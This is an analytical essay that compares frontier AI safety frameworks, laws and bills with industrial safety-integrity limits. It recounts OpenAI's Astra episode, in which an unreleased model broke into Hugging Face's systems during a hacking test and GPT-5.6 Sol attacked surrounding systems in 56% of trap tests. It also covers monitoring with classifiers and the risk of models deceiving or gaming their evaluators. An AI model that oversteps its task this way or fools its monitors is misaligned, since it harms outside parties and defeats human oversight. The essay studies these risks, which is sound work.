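OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers of dangerous capability. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An earlier version also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped because it didn't use them when applying the framework.

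A model can reach the Critical tier in any of three areas, and in each area either of two abilities is enough.

| Area | First ability | Second ability |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as a germ as bad as those in the top US risk class | Completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help, once connected to laboratory equipment |
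| Cybersecurity | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and writes working attacks on them, without human help | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Works as a superhuman research scientist | Produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

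For the last of these, OpenAI gives the example of repeating the advance from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. This fivefold acceleration is a much higher threshold than the doubling in Anthropic's policy. A company improving its models at the rate METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026 would probably be well short of OpenAI's threshold, although the two measures use different baselines.

In all three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For High capabilities, it already requires safeguards that meet a High standard and gives examples in an appendix. The Critical tier therefore has thresholds, but its safeguard standard is still undefined.

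The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which it can do on paper. Separately, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both during development and after release. OpenAI can decide whether they do without anyone outside the company agreeing. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a board committee provides oversight.

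OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. IEC 61508 has no provision that lets a refinery's operator reduce protection because a neighboring refinery has too little.

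### How the halt clause worked for Astra

OpenAI's clause was first tested on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It listed stricter security controls and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. The clause calls for a halt, but OpenAI had two possible grounds for doing less. It had not yet concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, and it could argue that the new controls were the missing specification. However, if a list OpenAI published the day after its finding was enough to satisfy the clause, the required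 halt could be very short.

OpenAI stopped some training completely, at least partly because of an accident. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while agents were running a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run and a significant amount of other work on Astra were still on hold. The company said it was slowing down because of both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, it linked the pause in training to the break-in alone.

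The stricter safeguards included new monitoring, in which classifiers check the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring increases the computing power needed for the work it covers by about 20%.

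On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run, its most important one. Four days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model with its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. By the time OpenAI formally placed Astra in the Critical tier, only some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

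*Path to Astra* requires safeguards that prevent malicious users from using the model to attack well-protected systems, and that quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

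These are large improvements, but the refusals still failed 8.5% of the time. A safety function with that failure rate would have a risk reduction factor of about 12, near the bottom of SIL 1. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI adds classifiers and account monitoring to the refusals, and real attackers can keep trying until something works. *Path to Astra* does not set a maximum failure rate for release.

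The test therefore had a mixed result. OpenAI disclosed an unwelcome finding quickly, delayed valuable work and spent heavily on security, and having a Critical tier probably helped cause this. But OpenAI never fully halted Astra's development, and it wrote the missing standard and judged its own compliance within a month. It had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way, but two weeks later OpenAI was still using its April 2025 thresholds.

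### Google DeepMind's recommended security

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds protection. The company published version 3.1 in April 2026. In version 3.0, from September 2025, it recommended the strictest security, in line with RAND's SL4, for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. SL4 is one level below SL5, which no company can yet meet. Google DeepMind recommended SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL2 for the weapons and cyberattack levels.

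Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a second kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, in some areas. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this and a new "Security Level 2+", but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

By default, the framework requires a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before a model with critical capabilities becomes generally available, according to ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies. This rule alone does not stop the company from training the model further. ConductAtlas also reports Google DeepMind's view that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. That is true of measures against theft, since a thief who cannot steal one company's model may steal a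 similar one from another, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

Google DeepMind left one of its levels without safeguards. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, proposed automated monitoring for models that could begin to undermine human control. It described protection against models that can evade such monitoring as a subject of active research, and did not commit the company to stopping development in the meantime. If a model had reached that level, staff would have known that monitoring was inadequate but not what to do next.

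### Meta's highest risk level

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta sorts models into moderate, high and critical risk. It does not release a high-risk model until it has reduced the risk to moderate. If a model is at critical risk, the highest level, Meta stops development, restricts access to a small number of experts and protects the model against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

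Unlike OpenAI, Meta considers safeguards when it assigns a model's risk level. A model is at critical risk if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. A plant engineer would call this the risk that remains after protection. This definition avoids creating a dangerous tier with unspecified safeguards, because the tier contains only models for which the available safeguards are not enough.

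The default is clear, but its application depends on how honestly Meta assesses its own mitigations. The word "uniquely" also makes the result depend on what other tools exist. If a rival released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own model no longer met the definition, even though that model would be no safer. Anthropic ruled out this kind of downgrade in 2023.

Under its framework, also from February 2025, Microsoft will by default pause both development and deployment if it finds any risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. In August 2025, xAI set numerical limits that required its model to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in its tests. xAI is an exception among these developers because it stated a maximum failure rate for a safeguard, though one in 20 would be only SIL 1 for a safety function.

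All these defaults are promises that a company can change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and finds that all 12 provide for updates.

### The promise in Seoul

Governments have tried to make such defaults more uniform. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

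The Seoul commitment is the broadest stopping rule that the leading developers have accepted, since it covers development as well as release and applies even if no one has specified the safeguards. If companies followed it strictly, it would supply a rule for every undefined tier. But the commitment is voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds, and no regulator checks the result. It also makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with that, unless the company counts only the risk its own models add.

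### Europe's rule for tiers not yet reached

The European Union's AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, whose safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in other ways.

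Under the code, a developer must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. These requirements address the problem of undefined tiers. Anthropic had made a similar promise to define the next level, but dropped it from its policy in March 2025, a few months before signing the code. However, the outline of safeguards only has to be general, so a developer could comply without knowing whether they would work.

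The code also says that a developer may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and that judgement must include a safety margin. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model. The developer makes the first judgement, but it must send its framework and safety reports to the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission can fine companies that break the underlying law.

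### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing their thresholds for catastrophic risk and the mitigations they will apply. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

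SB 53's effect at the top tier depends on what each company has promised, because the law does not require any particular action there, including stopping. If a company's framework includes a halt clause, ignoring it could be a violation, but the company can amend the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices match the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says also covers internal practices that go beyond current law. California may therefore be able to enforce only some of the company's promises, depending on which document contains them.

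IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes New York's law on advanced models as a transparency law like California's. It reported in June that the Illinois legislature had passed a similar measure, SB 315.

### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal law gives the US government a general power to block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

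Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

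The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development. Under it, a federal testing centre could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing new models. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs says the bill would provide for civil penalties and emergency power to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

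Under MONITOR's licence, a developer may not release a model without approval, even if nobody has worked out which safeguards the model needs. An emergency power lets development continue until an official has enough evidence to step in. A licence therefore works better for an undefined tier, but MONITOR's applies only to release, and an AI system that speeds up research can be dangerous before it is released.

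Timing is also a problem. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first warning about the model.

A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In California, lawmakers introduced bills on 7 December that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

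### Which defaults resemble the SIL 4 rule

The table sets these rules beside the limit in IEC 61508. For Google DeepMind, the thresholds and security levels are those of version 3.0.

| Rule and status | Threshold defined? | Safeguards defined? | Default if safeguards are missing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, above SIL 4 (standard) | Yes, a target below the bound | No | Find the risk reduction elsewhere | Designer, within a fixed limit |
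| OpenAI, Critical (company policy) | Yes | Not in the framework | Halt development until specified | Company leadership |
| Google DeepMind, critical levels (company policy) | Yes | Recommended security levels | No general release without an approved safety case | Company governance body |
| Meta, critical risk (company policy) | Yes | Tier applies when mitigation fails | Stop development | Company |
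| Anthropic, version 3.4 (company policy) | Yes | As recommended results | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Company leadership |
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Set by each company | Set by each company | Do not develop or deploy | Company |
| EU code (voluntary route to complying with a law) | Yes, including a tier not yet reached | In outline | Do not proceed unless risk is acceptable | Company, supervised by the EU |
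| SB 53 (state law) | Set by each company | Set by each company | Whatever the company's framework provides | Company; the state can seek penalties |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Through federal evaluations | Through federal evaluations | No release without approval | Government |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Through federal evaluations | No binding federal standards | Government may block the model | Government |
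| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Through federal evaluations | Government standards | Government may block the model | Government |

If the default is to stop, an undefined tier works much like the SIL 4 rule. IEC has written no requirements for SIL 5, but an engineer who needs that much protection still knows that the present design is not acceptable. OpenAI's halt clause and Meta's rule for critical risk work similarly. If a framework has no default, a developer can keep working at the most dangerous level while it decides what safeguards that level requires.

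The two cases are less alike in how the halt ends. OpenAI can comply by specifying safeguards for the Critical tier and then judging them sufficient. A plant owner has to change the plant, and could not get past the SIL 4 bound by writing a specification for SIL 5.

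## Does the reasoning behind the ceiling apply to frontier models?

The reasoning behind the SIL 4 limit is mostly about evidence, so it may apply to AI models as well as to electronics. Put as an argument about models, it has three premises:

1. For any safeguard or combination of safeguards, there is a greatest risk reduction that the available evidence can justify.
2. Some models, without safeguards, would exceed the tolerable risk by more than that.
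3. Only a smaller hazard, or a decision not to build or use the model, can then close the gap. A higher label for the safeguards cannot.

If all three are true, a framework needs a highest tier of safeguards and a rule for models that need more protection than that tier provides.

The premises include combinations because AI developers, like plant owners, can add other protection when one safeguard is not enough. The argument therefore works only if the limit holds for everything they can add.

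### An invented example

Suppose that a model without safeguards would have a 1 in 10 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that society tolerates a chance of 1 in a million. Both figures are invented. The safeguards would have to make the catastrophe 100,000 times rarer:

required factor = 0.1 ÷ 0.000001 = 100,000

Suppose also that the evidence about the safeguards supports a risk reduction factor of 100. The remaining risk is 0.1 ÷ 100, or 1 in 1,000 per year, which is 1,000 times too high. Renaming the safeguards "ASL-5" would not reduce that risk.

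The developer could add a second and a third safeguard with the same factor. The table shows the result in two cases: when the safeguards fail independently, and when 10% of each one's failures have a cause that disables all of them. It uses the same formula as for paired shut-off functions.

| Safeguards, each with a factor of 100 | Remaining yearly risk, independent failures | Remaining yearly risk, 10% shared causes |
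|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 9,250 |
| Three | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10,000 |

Three independent safeguards would reduce the risk to a tenth of the target. But if 10% of failures have a shared cause, three safeguards leave the risk at 100 times the target, and a fourth would hardly help. To meet the target with three, the developer would have to show that fewer than one in 1,000 failures has a shared cause.

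### How well AI safeguards hold

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who have both worked on safety-critical software for decades, compare AI evaluation with how engineers assess critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. They say an assessment has to establish how safe a system is and how confident anyone can be in that judgement. Engineers usually get this confidence from understanding in detail how the system works. Nobody understands a large trained model that well, so evaluators use black-box methods, which examine only inputs and outputs. One such method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods "deliver very low confidence".

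Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that developers can solve the problem by applying the same methods more thoroughly. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is outside anyone's personal experience, and industries that aim for it develop and justify their systems differently from makers of everyday products. Even a system that meets its safety requirements can be dangerous if those requirements are wrong. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check a system properly against its safety requirements. The accidents came from faults in the requirements themselves, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where the designers of a flight-control function called MCAS had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Developers of general-purpose models are more prone to this kind of mistake because they don't know what people will use the models for.

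Measured failure rates for guardrails were high until recently. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that jailbreaks succeeded tens of percent of the time in published evaluations, while traditional safety targets may allow one unsafe failure in a million operations. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, judged virtually all guardrails inadequate or unreliable at the time, because users could bypass them with jailbreaks or remove them with further training. The paper therefore recommends setting some thresholds as if the model had no guardrails.

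Safeguards have improved since then. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra's failure rate was 8.5%, nearly five times lower than an earlier model's. Reaching a failure rate of one in 100,000 through refusals alone would take about six more reductions by the same factor.

Astra also never attacked the surrounding systems in OpenAI's trap tests, but that result supports only a limited claim. By the formula for shut-off functions, 1,000 tests without a failure would show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 217. That assumes the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same in both. Raman and colleagues treat a model's ability to deceive its evaluators as a risk in its own right, partly because it could make other dangerous abilities look weaker than they are.

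It is easier to run enough tests on an AI model than on a shut-off valve, because a computer can send the model hundreds of thousands of requests without waiting for a valve to move. Choosing the right requests is harder, because an attacker looks for the particular inputs on which a safeguard fails, whereas pressure in a vessel rises for physical reasons.

An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

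1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The safeguard reduces the chance of success by a factor of 100 for a single attempt, but by a factor of less than 2 for someone who makes 100 attempts. Developers can limit the number of attempts by detecting and closing suspicious accounts, so it is more useful to measure the chance that a whole campaign succeeds than the failure rate for single requests.

Failure rates can also change quickly after a test. Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that red-teaming depends on the testers' expertise and creativity, which may not match those of real attackers. If someone later publishes a reliable jailbreak, others can use it until the developer responds. The safeguard then has a systematic failure, and the earlier test result no longer applies.

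The limit could rise as evidence improves. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest raising it by surrounding a poorly understood component with a guard, a simpler program that checks the component's actions as it runs. This works best where checking a result is easier than producing it. They also welcome research on "guaranteed safe" AI, which combines a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a program that verifies the system against both. However, they say this approach explicitly covers only three of the eight steps that engineers follow for critical systems. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal from the nonprofit SaferAI, reports that nobody had yet demonstrated a process that gives strong safety guarantees for large language models.

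The limit for AI safeguards may well move faster than the British limit for nuclear software, which has not changed since 1991. That is a good reason not to fix it permanently. But a developer must base each release decision on the evidence available at the time, and that evidence supports only a limited claim of risk reduction. The premise behind the ceiling therefore still holds, although any number attached to it will need regular revision.

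### Does a model have a separate safety function?

IEC's method assumes that engineers can assess a hazard and its protection separately, as with a pressure vessel and its shut-off valve. But in a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, the same network contains both the dangerous knowledge and the tendency to refuse. Bloomfield and Rushby say relying on adjustments to the model itself "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". Further training can also weaken the refusals while leaving the knowledge intact.

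Classifiers, identity checks and activity monitors are closer to safety functions. They are separate from the model, so a developer can turn one off and measure the difference. But they may share weaknesses with the model. McDermid and colleagues warn that two supposedly different models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. They are especially sceptical of safety arguments that rely on one AI system to show that another is safe. Such an argument could fail because both systems go wrong for the same reason, particularly if the model under assessment has learned to game its evaluation.

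The hazard is also difficult to define. McDermid and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety, which concerns a model's general abilities, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a product in a known setting. Engineers could not choose the right controls for a humanoid robot by studying the robot alone. In a care home, it might injure a frail resident who moves unexpectedly, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk might be maintenance workers, who would need a way to disable the robot before approaching it.

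Car makers sometimes assess a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. One of the three authors advised on such an assessment for a flat electric motor. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to an axle, or combine the two, and analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing an actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

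For this reason, McDermid and colleagues do not regard Google DeepMind's critical capability levels as hazards or failures in the usual sense. They compare these levels to an aircraft engine burst, which may cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. They also qualify their comparison between jailbreak rates and one-in-a-million targets, because how far a model is from acceptable risk depends on where people use it.

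In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose making the argument about a general-purpose model one part of a safety case for the whole system that uses it. Aviation takes a similar approach. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the US authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. The proposal suits a hospital or a ship, where someone is responsible for the whole system, but it helps less with a model that millions of people can use for their own purposes.

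A developer can still specify the setting by assuming the worst plausible one, such as use by a determined attacker with some scientific training. Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach plausible but complain that nobody explains how the worst cases were chosen. Raman and colleagues cite work by Khlaaf and others for a related criticism, that specialised thresholds for advanced misuse can distract from the hazards AI already poses. That criticism is about which risks a framework covers, and a framework that also covered discrimination or unreliable medical advice could still need a limit for weapons.

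These objections are good reasons not to give a model a SIL, because a SIL applies to a defined function with a defined demand. They do not weaken the claim that evidence limits how much credit a safeguard can receive. If developers cannot isolate a safeguard or describe the demands it will face, they can justify less credit for it than an engineer can for a valve.

### How large is the gap?

Calculating the required risk reduction takes one figure for the tolerable risk and another for the risk without safeguards. AI developers generally publish neither. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, none of them explicitly sets the total risk it will accept, and each sets it indirectly by choosing safeguards. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk as a limitation of current frameworks.

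Governments usually make this choice for other dangerous technologies. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, find that they do so in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Operators of US nuclear plants, for example, have to show that the chance of core damage is below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and the chance of a large radioactive release below 10⁻⁶.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that AI companies start setting numerical limits on risk too. A company would first set the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. It would then map the ways its model could lead to that harm and use the map to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That capability would be the threshold for stronger safeguards. The company would base its decisions mainly on this threshold, because it can test capabilities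 more reliably than it can estimate risks.

In their view, numerical limits put the focus on harm to society and let a company compare cyberattacks with biological weapons in the same units. They also think setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death for an individual. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the accepted yearly chance ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹, depending on the industry and country. The table combines the two ends of that range with invented figures for a model's unmitigated risk.

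| Yearly risk without safeguards | Factor needed if 10⁻⁶ is tolerable | Factor needed if 10⁻¹¹ is tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | None | 100,000 |

If the evidence supports a factor of 100, the safeguards are sufficient for the third model under the looser limit but fall short by a factor of 100,000 under the stricter one, so whether they are sufficient depends as much on the choice of limit as on what is known about the model.

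How strict a limit is also depends on the range of harms it covers. The US space industry once had separate limits for explosions, toxic releases and blast pressure during a launch, each about 30 in a million. It replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total barely changed, but each kind of accident could now make up more of it. An AI company could make its limits look strict by setting them for many narrow scenarios and never adding them up. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers rarely say how they combine risks, or whether one unacceptable risk makes a whole model unacceptable.

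The strongest objection to numerical limits, which Koessler and colleagues raise against their own proposal, is that nobody can estimate the risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Raman and colleagues add that for rare catastrophes, even honest estimates may span too wide a range to provide a clear line. Methods that rely on probabilities may also lead analysts to neglect dangers they cannot quantify. Ziosi and colleagues note that a single score can hide uncertainty and suggest false precision.

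Both papers that recommend thresholds allow for this weakness. Koessler and colleagues want numerical limits to inform decisions, but not determine them until estimates improve. Raman and colleagues would set thresholds well below the point of severe harm. If a model's developer intends to publish its weights, for example, the threshold might be halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also suggest comparing the limit with the top of the estimated range instead of the average. But they don't want every detectable increase in risk to count as intolerable, because that would punish developers for measuring carefully.

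Even without a reliable estimate of the unmitigated risk, a company can use the claim limit to work out how much hazard its safeguards can cover:

greatest acceptable unmitigated risk = tolerable risk × justified factor

If the tolerable risk is one in a million per year and the company can justify claiming that its safeguards reduce risk by a factor of 100, the model without safeguards can pose a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 per year. The company then has to argue that its model meets this limit. If it can't, it hasn't shown that the safeguards are enough, whatever the true risk is.

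*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* reaches nearly the same position. It pairs each capability threshold with a required level of control, so any two of tolerable risk, capability and control determine the third. In its fictional example, a model that scores 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. According to the framework, few safeguards exist for the worst risks, so capability is usually the main thing developers can vary. If the controls fall short, development has to stop until they are good enough.

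A claim that the hazard is small is also subject to a claim limit, because the argument for it may be wrong. Doubts about the hazard or the safeguards reduce confidence in the final figure.

No one has shown that a current model's risk exceeds the tolerable level by more than the reduction that can be justified for its safeguards. METR considered the catastrophic risk from automated research low for Anthropic's July 2026 models. OpenAI has placed Astra in its Critical tier, but nobody has published a calculation showing that Astra's safeguards reduce the threat to a tolerable level. The premise behind the ceiling is plausible, but not established, for some models that developers expect to build soon.

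### What changes if one company stops

When safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough, reducing the hazard itself avoids some of the difficulties with evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. The argument that the core does not contain enough of the right material is much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. A developer who can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability has the same kind of assurance.

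The other option is to stop, but here the comparison with a chemical plant is weaker. Closing a plant removes its explosive mixture, whereas if an AI company withholds a model, an attacker may be able to use a rival's. Suppose five companies have equally capable models and the most careful one withdraws. Attackers lose nothing, because they would have preferred the model with the weakest safeguards. The company's customers and revenue go to rivals that may spend less on safety, and it loses some of its influence over laws and industry practice. Stopping would then leave the total risk unchanged or increase it.

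This is the strongest form of the marginal-risk argument, and a developer can make it in good faith. OpenAI makes a version of it in its Preparedness Framework, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which says that a less careful rival could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Koessler and colleagues also think that marginal risk is usually the right measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. But they insist on measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

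Ziosi and colleagues describe a precedent from European transport regulation, a rule that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The rule makes sense for a new train if the public already accepts the risk of existing ones. But if existing AI models already exceed the tolerable risk, a new model could meet the rule and still exceed it.

The argument also depends on rivals having an equivalent model. The first company to reach a new level of capability has no such rival, so all the new risk counts as marginal risk. This is a serious weakness at the top of a scale, where thresholds describe abilities that few or no models have yet. The leading company could use the argument only by predicting that others will soon catch up, and its own release may help them do so.

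Accident risks from different companies add up, whereas an attacker who can't use one company's model can switch to another's. If five companies each have a separate 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing control of a model, the total is about 5 in 1,000. If one company stops, the total falls to about 4 in 1,000, provided that the others do not take more risks in response. That is still 4,000 times a limit of one in a million, so one company's decision would help but would not solve the problem.

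Every company can also make the marginal-risk argument at the same time. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Each of the five could show that its own model added little risk, even though all five might agree that the total was intolerable.

The total can also grow without any single step looking large. Suppose, as another invented example, that each generation of models adds 20% to the risk of the one before and that everyone considers 20% acceptable. After ten generations, the risk is more than six times higher:

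1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

Raman and colleagues call this kind of comparison a slippery slope. Ziosi and colleagues report the same worry from Alaga and Chen, who compare the problem to a frog in slowly heating water. Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers choose different baselines, including human performance, the world before such models existed, their own previous model and their competitors' models. A company that can choose its baseline after testing a model has considerable control over the result of the comparison.

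The marginal-risk argument shows that a single company may be unable to close the gap by stopping, but it does not make the remaining risk tolerable. Someone with authority over all the companies would therefore have to act. Behrens and Özcan note that every nuclear operator in a country follows the same national requirements, so none can justify weaker protection by pointing to a domestic competitor. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Almost all of them thought that an immediate halt after a breach was technically feasible, but getting rival governments to require one is a separate problem.

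Society can also close part of the gap by defending itself better. Such defences should be counted if they exist and work independently of the developer's safeguards. Raman and colleagues observe that people can often patch software faster and more cheaply than they can build physical defences against biological attacks, so they suggest a firm limit at an earlier stage for weapons than for hacking.

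### The case for leaving the top tier open

A developer may have good reasons not to specify safeguards for models that do not yet exist. It could misjudge which abilities are dangerous or commit itself to controls that become outdated, as Anthropic's experience showed. A company that has to write its own future standard also has an incentive to set one it can easily meet.

Kasirzadeh warned about the dangers of an open scale in her analysis of Anthropic's first policy. Biosafety levels end at 4, but Anthropic's levels continued upwards without a limit, which could suggest that developers will always be able to strengthen safeguards as fast as capabilities grow. She also feared that undefined levels would keep changing and encourage people to put off difficult decisions. She called for experts and policymakers to discuss whether more reliable upper limits were possible, but did not conclude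 that every scale must be closed.

Much of this disagreement disappears if a framework treats capabilities and safeguards separately. Nobody knows where capabilities will stop, so a list of capability thresholds can reasonably remain open. But the credit a developer gives its present safeguards has a limit, which the developer can state without guessing about future models or controls. It can also state what will happen to a model that needs more credit than the limit allows. Such a rule contains no list of controls that could become outdated. Koessler and colleagues argue similarly that regulation that limits risk avoids locking in safety measures too early, because companies can choose how to meet the limit.

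Existing frameworks differ on what happens when safeguards are not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that commitments vary in whether they include deleting a model's weights or only pausing development. The difference matters if the model is dangerous to possess, because a company that pauses development still has weights that someone could steal.

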